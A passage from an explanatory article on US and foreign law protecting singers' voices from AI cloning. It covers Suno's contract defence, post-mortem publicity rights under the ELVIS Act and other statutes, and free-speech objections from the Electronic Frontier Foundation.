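Suno argues in its second motion that the artists gave up these rights in their contracts and are trying to recover them through state law. This could be true of only some plaintiffs. A typical recording contract gives the label the recordings and lets it use the artist's name and picture to promote them. Whether an old clause of that kind covers new songs in an artificial voice depends on its wording, and independent artists may have signed nothing similar. These differences are also a problem for the plaintiffs, who have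 to persuade the judge that their claims are alike enough for one class action.

American precedent gives Suno some support. Elektra Records licensed Sony to use a sample of Debra Laws's recording "Very Special" in a Jennifer Lopez song. Laws sued over the use of her voice and lost in *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), because the Ninth Circuit treated her complaint as concerning a licensed recording, which copyright law governs. A voice clone resembles both her case and that of Waits. Like the Doritos singer's imitation, its output contains none of the original recording, but the developer needed that recording to make the clone. The Beijing court, applying different law, ruled for the performer on almost the same question.

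The ELVIS Act lets a label with an exclusive recording contract sue on the artist's behalf. This helps a singer who can't afford a lawsuit, but the Act doesn't require the label to sue a company that has become its business partner.

### Rights after death

Copyright in a recording continues after the singer dies, and its owner can still object to copying. Legal protection of the voice itself after death is less predictable. The table gives the position under the main statutes and bills.

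| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs or their licensees keep using the rights commercially |
| California | In force; rules on digital replicas of the dead since January 2025 | 70 years |
| New York | In force since May 2021 | 40 years |
| NO FAKES Act | Not law | Up to 70 years in the 2025 version |
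| Denmark's bill | Planned start March 2026 | 50 years |

Presley died in 1977, and his estate has licensed his name and image ever since, so it should easily meet Tennessee's condition of continued use. Someone like Blaze Foley, whose name an uploader used for a fake song, may have no heir active enough to meet it.

Whether a singer's publicity rights survive death can depend on the state where the singer lived. Marilyn Monroe died in California, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that her estate had inherited no publicity rights. The estate had long maintained, partly for tax reasons, that her home was in New York, which at that time did not recognise publicity rights after death.

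In Japan, the right of publicity comes from personality rights, and many lawyers think it ends when the person dies. The families of the singers hide and Hibari Misora therefore may not have had the legal right to block synthetic versions of the singers' voices, although whoever owned the recordings did.

### Free expression

Like Suno, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises free speech concerns. In *Tell Congress*, written for the group, Trendacosta (2026) says the NO FAKES Act would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of dealing with the real harms to privacy. Musicians use other people's voices to comment on them, as impressionists have long done. Drake's attack on Kendrick Lamar would have made little sense without Tupac Shakur's voice.

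American courts have ruled both for and against musicians who objected to being imitated. In 2008 a judge in Michigan refused to stop the video game Guitar Hero from using a licensed cover that closely imitated a hit by the Romantics, partly because the game was itself an expressive work. Three years later a California appeal court let the band No Doubt sue the same publisher over Band Hero, in which players could make exact likenesses of the members perform songs they had never agreed to sing. The court reasoned that the publisher had added nothing creative to the likenesses and was using the band for what it was famous for. A clone that sings an ordinary new love song resembles the second case, while one that makes a politician's favourite singer mock the politician would be much easier to defend as comment.

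The ELVIS Act exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, and the Danish bill has similar exceptions. These exceptions are adequate for a court, which has months to consider one song. They work less well for a platform that has to act on a notice within days and would be liable for leaving up an unlawful clone but face little penalty for removing a lawful parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection is therefore stronger against a duty to remove songs than against the singer's right to sue.

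Tennessee's definition of a voice does not mention computers, so in principle a human mimic could infringe a singer's rights, and a new singer with a naturally similar timbre might receive complaints. *Midler* avoided this problem by requiring a deliberate imitation, whereas Tennessee requires only that the person knew the use was unauthorised. A singer using her own voice should be safe under either rule because she is not simulating anyone, but she may have to prove that the voice is hers.
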